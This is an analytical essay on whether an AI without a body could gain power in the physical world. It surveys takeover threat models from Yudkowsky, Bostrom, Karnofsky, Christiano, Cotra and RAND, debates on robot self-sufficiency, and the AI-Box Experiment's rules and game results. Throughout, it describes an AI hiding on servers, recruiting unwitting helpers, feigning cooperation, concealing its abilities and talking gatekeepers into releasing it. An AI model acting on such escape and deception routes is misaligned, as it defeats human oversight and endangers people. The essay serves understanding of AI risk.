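Instant thinking makes this project only 2.2 times faster. But the table assumes that the cleverer designer runs the same trials on a drug of the same quality, which is too pessimistic. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so on average a company needs about ten attempts for each success. If better design let half of them succeed, it would need two, though each attempt would still take years. A more effective drug can also be tested in a shorter trial, because the number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the size of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter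 as many patients.

During the Covid pandemic, for example, Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of a vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until that December. Nearly all the time in between went on testing and manufacture, even though governments paid in advance and let some stages overlap. The design was quick partly because researchers had already spent years studying related viruses.

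A hostile system would not need a regulator's approval or a patient's consent, so the limits that humans impose would constrain it differently. Amodei says that an AI with good values would respect these limits, and that an AI without such values is a separate problem. But ignoring the rules would not make cells grow faster, and it would give people a reason to interfere.

### Results from laboratories and from mathematics

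The most direct test of whether AI advice helps people do physical work took place in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five biology tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

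Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27 per cent and 12 per cent.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit; it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further before they stopped. The models may therefore have helped modestly or not at all, but they didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests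 some of what they needed was easier to show than to describe.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the physical work was only part of the bottleneck, though Kelly might have predicted that it was the whole of it. They and their colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, 60 people with language models got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 were following a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Many of the others had failed at the thinking stage, often after bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a trial with current models might well find a larger benefit. But the organisers had supplied the laboratory and the materials, which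 anyone working alone would have had to get first.

Language models helped much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems that took up to 13 hours. Those with language models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems for which there were expert scores. The models often did even better without the novices. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between 1.4 and 4 does not exactly measure the difficulty of laboratory work, but it is in the direction Kelly would expect.

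Working scientists describe something similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey of 637 scientists from September 2026. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Robots could clear some of the backlog, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are expensive and mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

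Better judgement about which experiments to run could also clear some of it, but current systems are not yet reliable at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well and often had the relevant knowledge, since a one-sentence hint could bring it out. The scoring compared their answers with the laboratory's actual decisions, so a good idea that nobody there had tried might have lost marks. Weak judgement of this kind is a fault in thinking, and a superintelligence by definition would not have it.

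AI has done best in mathematics, which requires no laboratory work. Hall reports that it has solved a few open mathematical problems, while drug discovery and experimental biology have not sped up nearly as much. In his essay on the power of intelligence, Yudkowsky lists a great mathematical proof alongside a visit to Mars and cures for cancer and ageing, as promises that sound absurd when made together.

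Of those feats, a proof is the one most suited to a system that can't act in the physical world. Numbers don't change while someone studies them, and nobody tries to hide them. A mathematician needs no samples or permits. Above all, a computer can check each step for the system, so it can make a vast number of mistakes with almost no consequence. Hall quotes Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google who worked on the survey, on the contrast with biology, where someone who predicts what a protein does must make it in a laboratory and test it in a living system. However much capability a proof shows, it also gives the system that finds it no power over anything.

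Other work falls between a proof and a drug trial. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. The announcement caused controversy, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). Software can search recorded DNA sequences for such patterns, but finding out what a pattern does takes experiments.

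Programming is closer to mathematics because a computer can run the tests. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Claude model and gave them eight hours to make a piece of software run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so a better model alone made them about 1.8 times as fast.

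Breaking into a computer is also more like proving a theorem than running a drug trial. An attacker can rehearse on a copy of the same software and usually learns within seconds whether an attempt worked. If greater intelligence quickly gives a confined or bodiless system any means of action, it will probably do so through tasks of this kind, long before the system could design and build a new machine.

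## What would an AI without a body need in order to act on the world?

To act on the world, a program that slipped out of its makers' control would need a foothold, meaning some means of action that others couldn't quickly take away, such as money, a rented server or a person willing to run errands. A fugitive with a phone and a bank account has a foothold, because they can rent a room and order food. But the fugitive still depends on farmers, drivers and shopkeepers, and would starve if they all vanished. The program would likewise depend on the people who keep computers running. To do without them for good, it would also need machines that could do everything those people now do.

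Stories of AI takeover often argue in detail for how an AI would gain a foothold, but assume that it could then do without people. Sceptics tend to jump from showing that a program depends on people to concluding that people would stay in control of it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, points out that to win a conflict "it is not enough to make the other side lose". If everyone in a society like today's suddenly died, the AI that had killed them would probably be doomed too.

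### From a channel to a foothold

Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim about what an AI without a body could do. *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the intellectual work people do, to kill everyone. In it, he writes that a mind with high enough cognitive powers and "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" would easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

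Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel carries in a given time. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much counts as medium, but elsewhere in the list he says that "being able to produce outputs that humans look at" would probably be enough for a system much smarter than people. By that standard an ordinary chat window qualifies. His main example has four steps:

1. The system sends a message through the channel.
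2. Somebody outside does what it asks, for pay or out of conviction, without knowing that an AI sent it.
3. The result is a tool that the system can use without that person.
4. The tool builds better tools, until the system needs nothing more from people.

A stranger could plausibly be persuaded to act on a message. A reader of Lee's 2023 article in Understanding AI pointed out that anyone can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. Another reader noted that Amazon warehouse staff already pick and pack goods on a machine's instructions, so a program that took over the warehouse could send goods anywhere without the staff noticing. These helpers don't have to be loyal to the AI or even know it exists. Lee liked the examples but had trouble seeing how a system would get from traffic jams and swarms of toy drones to taking over the world.

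Bostrom had described a longer route in chapter 6 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of that chapter, lists six abilities that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Bostrom thinks an AI with only some of these abilities could use them to get the others. For instance, an AI that was good at AI research but bad with people could use its research ability to improve its social skills.

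In his scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes steadily better at helping them improve it. At some point it contributes more to its own improvement than they do, and its intelligence rises very fast. It then secretly works out a long-term plan while pretending to cooperate, and escapes human control if it has to. Finally it acts in the open, perhaps starting by killing people so that nobody can oppose it.

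Bostrom calls the six abilities "superpowers". By his definition, an AI has a superpower at hacking only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of the world combined, including every security expert and all their software. Hardly anyone would deny that such a system could get a foothold. It is less certain whether a program that researchers are still improving would reach that level in any area. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the summary quotes, questions whether a gain in intelligence would bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom expects the relation of a supercomputer to a person to be like that of a person to a mouse, but Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" He notes that brains grew far more before humans appeared than they did afterwards, yet the earlier growth had no comparable effect.

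Members of the reading group also argued over whether money alone would be enough. One worried that an AI could gain a large share of the world's wealth by trading. Another replied that governments would shut the stock markets and make buyers sign on paper in person before they let that happen. A bank balance is useful only while other people honour it, and they have more reason to stop honouring it as it becomes larger and more unusual.

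### Numbers instead of genius

Holden Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes an AI that can do what a remote worker can do, and no more. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that all such systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate with one another, and he asks how many of them there would be.

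Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, much as Microsoft spends a fortune to develop Windows but anyone can run a copy cheaply. Whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run copies of it, and a simple division gives the number:

copies running for a year = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky takes his estimates of both quantities from a report by Ajeya Cotra and gets several hundred million copies. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the American armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The estimates are rough, but even if the total were ten times too high, there would still be tens of millions of copies, more than ten times the American armed forces. The copies could also earn money, which they or their owners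 could spend on hardware to run more copies.

Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even if they could never come to Earth.

Humans could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky argues that the AIs would therefore need a base safe from shutdown, and could get one by recruiting human allies to rent property for them, or by hiding on a company's servers while appearing to do their jobs. From there they would make money and develop enough military equipment to "overpower civilization".

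Lee says in the comments at Understanding AI that he couldn't accept this last step. He grants the AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asks what it would do with them. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The skilled workers the AI hired would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. If the AI built on a deserted Pacific island instead, it would have no port or airport, and the American government would notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world could make small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment. He admits that a superintelligence might think of something he can't.

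Lee's objections are strong against an AI that has to build an army in secret, but much weaker against AIs that people have already put to work in factories and armed forces. Karnofsky expects people to do this by default, because it would be profitable, and so to give the AIs most of their foothold. Lee concedes it is "totally plausible" that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything, which is why he wants people to avoid doing so. A box would protect against that danger only if the owners were willing to give up the income from several hundred million AI workers.

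### Could a mind design its way to independence?

Yudkowsky's usual example relies on molecular manufacturing rather than factories or armies. Molecular manufacturing would use machines the size of molecules to build things piece by piece. In *AGI Ruin*, much as in the protein-folding scenario that Kelly criticised, an unwitting helper does a little laboratory work that gives the AI a crude set of molecular machines. These build better ones, which can reproduce using sunlight and elements from the air. Such machines would not need power stations, mines or lorries, so the AI would gain its foothold and its independence at almost the same time.

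Bostrom describes a similar technology in a passage where humans die as a side effect. The AI's "nanotech factories" cover the Earth with solar panels, reactors and computing centres, perhaps within weeks, and he compares the effect on humans to habitat destruction. Without this technology or something equally fast, both writers would need to explain in another way how an AI comes to manage without people. Nintil's blog essay *Set Sail For Fail?* criticises writers on takeover because they often assert this stage without much detail and cite self-replicating nanotechnology as one of the reasons an AI would win.

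Scientists have argued for decades about whether such machines are possible. The engineer Eric Drexler set out designs and calculations for them in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected that the "fingers" needed to place single atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Smalley answered that the machines in cells work in water and can't make things like steel. In 2006, a committee of the American National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict from calculations how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be, and it called for experiments.

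Yudkowsky calls his example a lower bound, meaning that he expects a superintelligence to find a plan at least as good, though not necessarily this one. That is fair reasoning if the plan works, just as a chess beginner who has found a checkmate can be sure that a grandmaster would do no worse. But if the beginner has overlooked a defence, the move proves nothing about what the grandmaster can achieve. Living cells show that some machines of this general kind are possible, though bacteria have not evolved into anything like Yudkowsky's version in billions of years.

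Even if the machines are possible, the AI would have to design them with few or no experiments. Yudkowsky gives three reasons to think it could. First, DeepMind's program AlphaZero surpassed everything humans knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself. Second, critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, until DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely did it. Third, it should be possible to learn much more than people do from less evidence, since the theoretical limit is only that each bit of information can rule out at most half of the remaining probability.

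That limit allows very fast learning. If a million designs are equally likely to be the one that works, 20 yes-or-no tests are enough to find it, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. A human laboratory might need thousands of tests. However, 20 tests are enough only if the right design is among the million and every test splits the remaining designs exactly in half and gives an error-free answer. If each test took a week, the search would still take 20 weeks.

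The two DeepMind programs are weaker evidence than they look. The rules of Go are short and complete, so AlphaZero could play millions of games inside a computer, with a definite winner each time. Nobody has rules for molecular machines that a computer can run both quickly and exactly. AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. It is a good example of thought replacing experiments, but only after people had done a great many. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the list that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive to serve as training. A system would therefore have to get a new kind of machine nearly right with very little practice. Perhaps it could, but neither program has done anything like that.

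### Would the world stand still in the meantime?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees with more of *AGI Ruin* than most of its critics do. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says that if incredibly powerful, hostile systems were running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. The lack of robots doesn't comfort him, because he thinks the gap between a world where AI only does research and one where it controls killer robots everywhere may be less than a year.

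He disputes that a system able to design molecular machines would appear in a world otherwise like ours. By then, he argues, somewhat weaker systems would already have killed people "in more boring ways" or have enormously advanced human research. He expects AI to improve itself much as human researchers improve it, with no threshold at which progress suddenly takes off. He also expects the first great technological projects by AI to be large collaborations made up of small tasks, on which developers can train systems with quick feedback. Many people would take part at first, and fewer over time.

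Yudkowsky might reply that a system could hide its abilities until it was ready to act. Christiano thinks training makes this unlikely, because developers keep adjusting their systems to do impressive things, and the adjustments remove any system that holds back. So he expects that before an AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

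This seems right about abilities that developers want and test for, such as designing a drug or writing software. It is less convincing about abilities they don't test for, since a system could be excellent at its job without anyone learning how well it deceives people. A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and Christiano himself thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond to an agreed risk in a "totally unproductive way".

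In Christiano's picture, a single rogue system would face people with AI systems almost as good as itself, rather than the defences of 2022. Those systems might already have fixed the weak software and taken up the easy opportunities, which he calls the "free energy" that a hostile AI could otherwise use to grow explosively. But if most of those systems were hostile too, as Karnofsky supposes, they would help the rogue instead of the defenders.

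### The people who keep the computers running

Without molecular machines, an AI would still depend on people for electricity and repairs. Lee based his 2023 article partly on this dependence, observing that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to mend overhead power lines and underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace broken servers. If an AI killed the people who do these jobs, it would eventually stop working too, though perhaps not at once.

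Cotra defines the alternative, self-sufficiency, in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human dropped dead. The AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips from it, build data centres to house the chips and power stations to run them, and repair all of it. They would also have to find substitutes as particular materials ran out.

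Much of the knowledge needed to run chip factories isn't written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories going again, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know some small thing about how a particular machine behaves. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Learning by trial and error would only work if the AI's power supply and existing chips lasted until it had learned.

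A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that has long worked on nuclear strategy, reached a similar conclusion about what an AI would need. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes their work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). They rated three scenarios:

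| Scenario | RAND's judgement | Main obstacle for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Catastrophic, but would most likely leave survivors | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Engineered pandemic | A plausible extinction threat | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI reached them too |
| Heating the climate | Not with carbon dioxide, but possible with much stronger industrial gases | It would have to hide production on a huge scale from international monitoring |

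The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four conditions. It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective. It would have to control physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because some people would survive the collapse of society and it would still have to find them.

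RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident. The study is a good test of whether an AI could kill everyone with threats we already understand, but it can't rule out a new technology of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. Its standard is also human extinction, so an AI that fell short of it might still kill billions.

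### How soon could machines do that work?

Cotra thinks there might be a self-sufficient AI population by the start of 2031, and that there is more likely than not to be one by early 2036. Lee thinks the chance of this happening within 20 years is less than 10 per cent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the robots' "brains" are the main problem, in which case better AI would make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are poor as well. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. A human body also works for decades and heals from cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Lee learned caution from Starship, a company whose robots he saw delivering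 lunches on a university campus. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

The software that controls robots is improving. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that large language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other systems, trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

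Folding a shirt is a short job in which a mistake does little harm, whereas mending a power line takes a long series of different actions, and the chance of failure grows with each one. If a robot gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will complete a ten-step repair about 60 per cent of the time and a 50-step repair only 8 per cent of the time, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. We also can't infer from a robot's skill at folding laundry how often it will break down or how much it will cost to fix, which is the problem Lee stresses most.

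Repair matters so much because the number of robots at work depends on how long each one lasts:

working robots = robots built per year × working life in years

In the debate, Lee is thinking of 100 million to a billion robots, while Cotra puts current production at perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year. The table shows what it would take to keep 100 million robots at work, starting from production of 10,000 a year.

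| Working life of each robot | Robots needed per year | Doublings of production needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 10 million | 10 |
| One year | 100 million | 13 |
| One week | 5.2 billion | 19 |

If production doubled every year, having robots that last a week instead of ten years would add about nine years of waiting. That is less than a quarter of the roughly 40 years between Cotra's forecast and Lee's, so they must disagree about much else. The bottom row is a worst case, because a worn-out elbow can be replaced without throwing away the whole robot.

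Binder used the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast production could double. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because there is little point in building factories much faster when nobody would be available to staff them. If robots could do all the work, the economy could put its output into more factories and robots. Binder calculates that it could then double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays, using only the production methods of 2017.

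Binder argues that robot hardware would be good enough for an AI that could already do the cognitive work humans do, including controlling machines. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine can do skilled work if somebody competent controls it. The financial incentive would also be strong. A $30,000 robot that worked round the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. This calculation leaves out repairs, electricity and the cost of the AI, and assumes the robot never stops.

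Even so, Binder doesn't expect the change to be instant, because few robots and machine tools exist to start with. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This pace is much faster than Lee expects, but much slower than the days or weeks in Bostrom's passage about nanotechnology.

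Binder is not worried that some tasks may resist automation. He points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers. But that economy would still depend on people, and would stop if they stopped working. Lee expects this dependence to last a long time, with machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person doing the rest. The growth Binder describes and the dependence Lee expects could both happen.

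### Keeping people at work instead

An AI that still needed people for physical work could keep them to do it. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might take over the world and hold it securely while depending on humans for key physical tasks. In her debate with Lee, she imagines unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI supplying the expertise by telling them what to do.

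Lee agrees that this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, if the people were willing, but he doesn't think they would be. He also thinks that running such a society would take tens of millions of people, because the awkward jobs are scattered over the whole world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra thinks it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the work, with only thousands of people to do the rest. Both believe that today it would take tens of millions of people.

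How an AI could get its labour depends greatly on how many workers it needs. A few thousand could be volunteers, or people it had bribed or threatened. Managing tens of millions would take something more like a government, and those workers would have some power of their own. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, while rulers who live off oil revenue can often ignore them. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would be more like a government that depends on taxes, but as robots improved, it could more easily ignore those people.

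Lee is probably right that few people would knowingly take orders from a hostile AI in their ear. But people might keep it running without obeying it or even knowing about it. Engineers keep a power station going for their families and the local hospital, and it also supplies any AI on the same grid. To cut the AI off, people would have to find out which computers it was using, agree to shut them down and accept the loss of whatever else those computers did. If it had spread to data centres in many countries, those running nearly all of the centres would have to do the same.

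An AI's dependence on people protects them much better against extinction than against losing control. An AI that needs engineers can't kill them or wreck the farms and hospitals they rely on, but it could still control the money, the weapons and the important decisions.

Some of Lee's readers at Understanding AI wanted laws to keep AI dependent on people. One suggested banning humanoid robots and others dexterous enough to replace people, partly to make sure that "the computers still need us to maintain them". Another thought it would be enough to require an on-site worker to control every repair robot. The first reader replied that a wireless connection is harder for inspectors to spot than nimble hands. Either rule would have to hold worldwide. Binder doubts that any such rule could last, since a country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years.

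## What happened in the AI-Box Experiment?

Most of the ways a system could act on its thinking start with a person doing what it asks. For a system in a box, that person would be the gatekeeper, and in 2002 Yudkowsky turned the conversation between them into a game.

The game grew out of an argument Yudkowsky kept having, which he wrote out as a dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a post to a mailing list. One person proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a much smarter one would talk the programmers into releasing it. The first person can't imagine any words that would do this, since a gatekeeper can always say no. The second then offers a test in which they will talk in a private chat for at least two hours,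 with the second person playing the AI. If the first person still hasn't released it, the second will pay $10.

Nathan Russell took up the offer in March 2002 and let Yudkowsky out. David McFadzean played in July, for $20. He knew about Russell's result and still could not imagine what even a superhuman AI could say to persuade him, but he let Yudkowsky out too.

### The rules

Those two games, Yudkowsky's best-known wins, had only two agreed rules: a two-hour minimum and secrecy. After the second game, he published a fuller protocol for future players. He wrote that he had followed its rules for the AI party (the person playing the AI) in both games, and that he wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

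The AI party may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or hire real thugs. The only real money at stake is the sum the AI party pays for failing. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. It doesn't count if the AI party tricks the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question, or if the gatekeeper accepts something a real AI could obviously use to get loose, such as plans for a molecular factory or a limited internet connection. Yudkowsky made these rules because he was defending the very strong claim that a superhuman mind could take over a human mind through text alone. Bribes and loopholes might well free a real AI, but they would not test that claim.

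The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time and can't spend it listening to music. Otherwise the gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by using bad logic, dropping out of character or simply refusing. Until the time is up, the AI party can lose only by conceding, so the gatekeeper can't threaten to destroy the AI as soon as it argues for its freedom. The AI party can still win after that if the gatekeeper chooses to keep talking.

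A single gatekeeper has both the physical ability and the right to release the AI. The gatekeeper can't make the AI party convince an imaginary committee, and can't consult real friends. Yudkowsky accepts that a real AI might escape through a night janitor with a mobile phone if security were lax, but the experiment was not about that. He wrote the gatekeeper's rules to fit somebody who says, "I can't imagine how even a real superhuman AI could persuade me once I've made up my mind."

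The AI party also decides the results of any test in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI party can say that it has supplied one, and the gatekeeper can't reply that the cure killed the patients. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI party can skip ahead a week. The AI party also decides what an inspection of the AI's source code finds, because Yudkowsky assumes that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. The gatekeeper can ignore all of this and answer that the AI is staying in the box, however its makers built it.

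Finally, the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. This is partly to spare them embarrassment, since the AI party may use any form of persuasion, however unethical. Yudkowsky gave another reason when a member of the mailing list asked to see the conversations. He didn't want people to read them and say that they would not have been convinced. He thought that if people didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to believe that it couldn't happen to them. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", as if there were a code that gave full control of a person. He later said that he had used no especially clever trick and had just done it the hard way.

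Yudkowsky meant the game to settle a dispute, not to be fair, and if one side had no chance of winning, that would settle it too. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". At first he played only against people who seriously proposed boxing a superhuman AI and could not imagine how it would persuade them. He also suggested variants that he had no time to run. In one, the AI party has to persuade a majority of a committee. In another, the gatekeeper can open the box but isn't authorized to. In a third, the AI party can win by getting a disguised means of escape past the gatekeeper, while an outside judge reads the chat. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, proposed that other people question the gatekeeper publicly before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was.

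### The games

Yudkowsky played five games and got out in three. Other people then played the game on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that he founded. The best-documented of these players, the pseudonymous Tuxedage, described his games in a series of posts that includes *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) and *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. A player called pinkgothic reported a win as the AI in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), and a software engineer called datawitch reported a defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024).

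| Date | AI party | Gatekeeper | Money | Did the AI get out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | AI party pays $10 for failing | Yes |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | AI party pays $20 for failing | Yes |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | Yes |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | No |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | No |
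| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | – | No |
| By September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | – | No, conceded after 80 minutes |
| By September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Gatekeeper pays $20 to play, $40 more for losing | Yes |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Gatekeeper pays $300 to play, $750 for losing | No |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | As with Alexei | No |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | – | – | Yes |
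| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | None | Yes |

Yudkowsky broke his own policy in his last three games. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He thought they were curious rather than sincerely sure that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. He won the first game, lost the next two and stopped. Shulman, who released him, later explained that he had wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, so he had gone in intending not to care about the money. Shulman doubts that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason outside the game to win.

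Tuxedage changed the rules to suit the AI party. Under Yudkowsky's protocol, a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse Facebook during the game. Tuxedage required gatekeepers to consider the arguments, reply, and do nothing else during the game. His only win as the AI with a detailed account was against SoundLogic, who had won all his earlier games as gatekeeper. When readers asked SoundLogic whether he still endorsed releasing the AI, he said at first that he wasn't sure, and later that he didn't. He thought it more accurate to say that Tuxedage had brought on a phase in which SoundLogic wanted to let the AI out than to call it a momentary lapse, because the state of mind had lasted quite a while.

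Tuxedage then sold two more games to the highest bidders, partly to find out whether he had been lucky. The first was against Alexei, who had written that he didn't understand how people kept letting the AI out. It lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Alexei worried that an AI party who controlled the story could invent a situation that left him no reasonable choice, so they changed the rules to give him that control. He could declare, for example, that the AI's makers had ignored safety. Alexei won, but said he had come close to losing a couple of times, and believed he would have lost under the original rules. He had expected to win because he couldn't think of an argument that would persuade him, and he now called that "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded".

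The second game took five hours and about 17,000 words, and the gatekeeper has stayed anonymous. He had expected an easy win. He studied Tuxedage's earlier reports and used deception of his own rather than just holding out, and Tuxedage noticed the deception only halfway through. The gatekeeper said afterwards that there was a large chance he would have given in if those reports had been less detailed. Tuxedage called him the hardest gatekeeper he had faced. Tuxedage was unsure what his games proved, and left readers to decide whether he had won by skill or luck.

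Before and after these games, Tuxedage asked each gatekeeper to estimate some probabilities, including one about an "oracle", a superhuman AI that people use only to answer questions.

| Gatekeeper | Chance of losing to Tuxedage, before the game | Result | Chance of losing to an oracle, before | The same, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundLogic | 1%, then 10% after hearing about earlier games | Lost | 30% | 99–100% |
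| Alexei | 2% | Won | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Anonymous | Under 1% | Won | 50% | Over 80% |

All three gatekeepers rated the AI's chances higher after playing, including the two who had kept it in. Tuxedage's forecasts were no more accurate than theirs. He had given himself a 90 per cent chance against Alexei, before they changed the rules, and 85 per cent against the anonymous gatekeeper, but he lost both games.

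By the end of 2013, Tuxedage put his record at three wins and three losses, which seems to include his win as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider. After the two late losses, he had played the AI four times and been let out once.

Because the logs are kept private, outsiders mostly have to take the players' word for the results. Tuxedage let Leotal read the log of the SoundLogic game, and Alexei read the log of the anonymous one. Both confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This makes it less likely that anyone invented the games, although both readers were former opponents of Tuxedage and belonged to the same small community.

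Datawitch's game was less formal. Datawitch lives with Ra, who played the AI, and they typed to each other from separate rooms. They left out the usual $20 because it meant little to datawitch, who had thought only a superintelligence could win. The game lasted about four hours, so datawitch released the AI well after the two-hour minimum and could have stopped talking instead.

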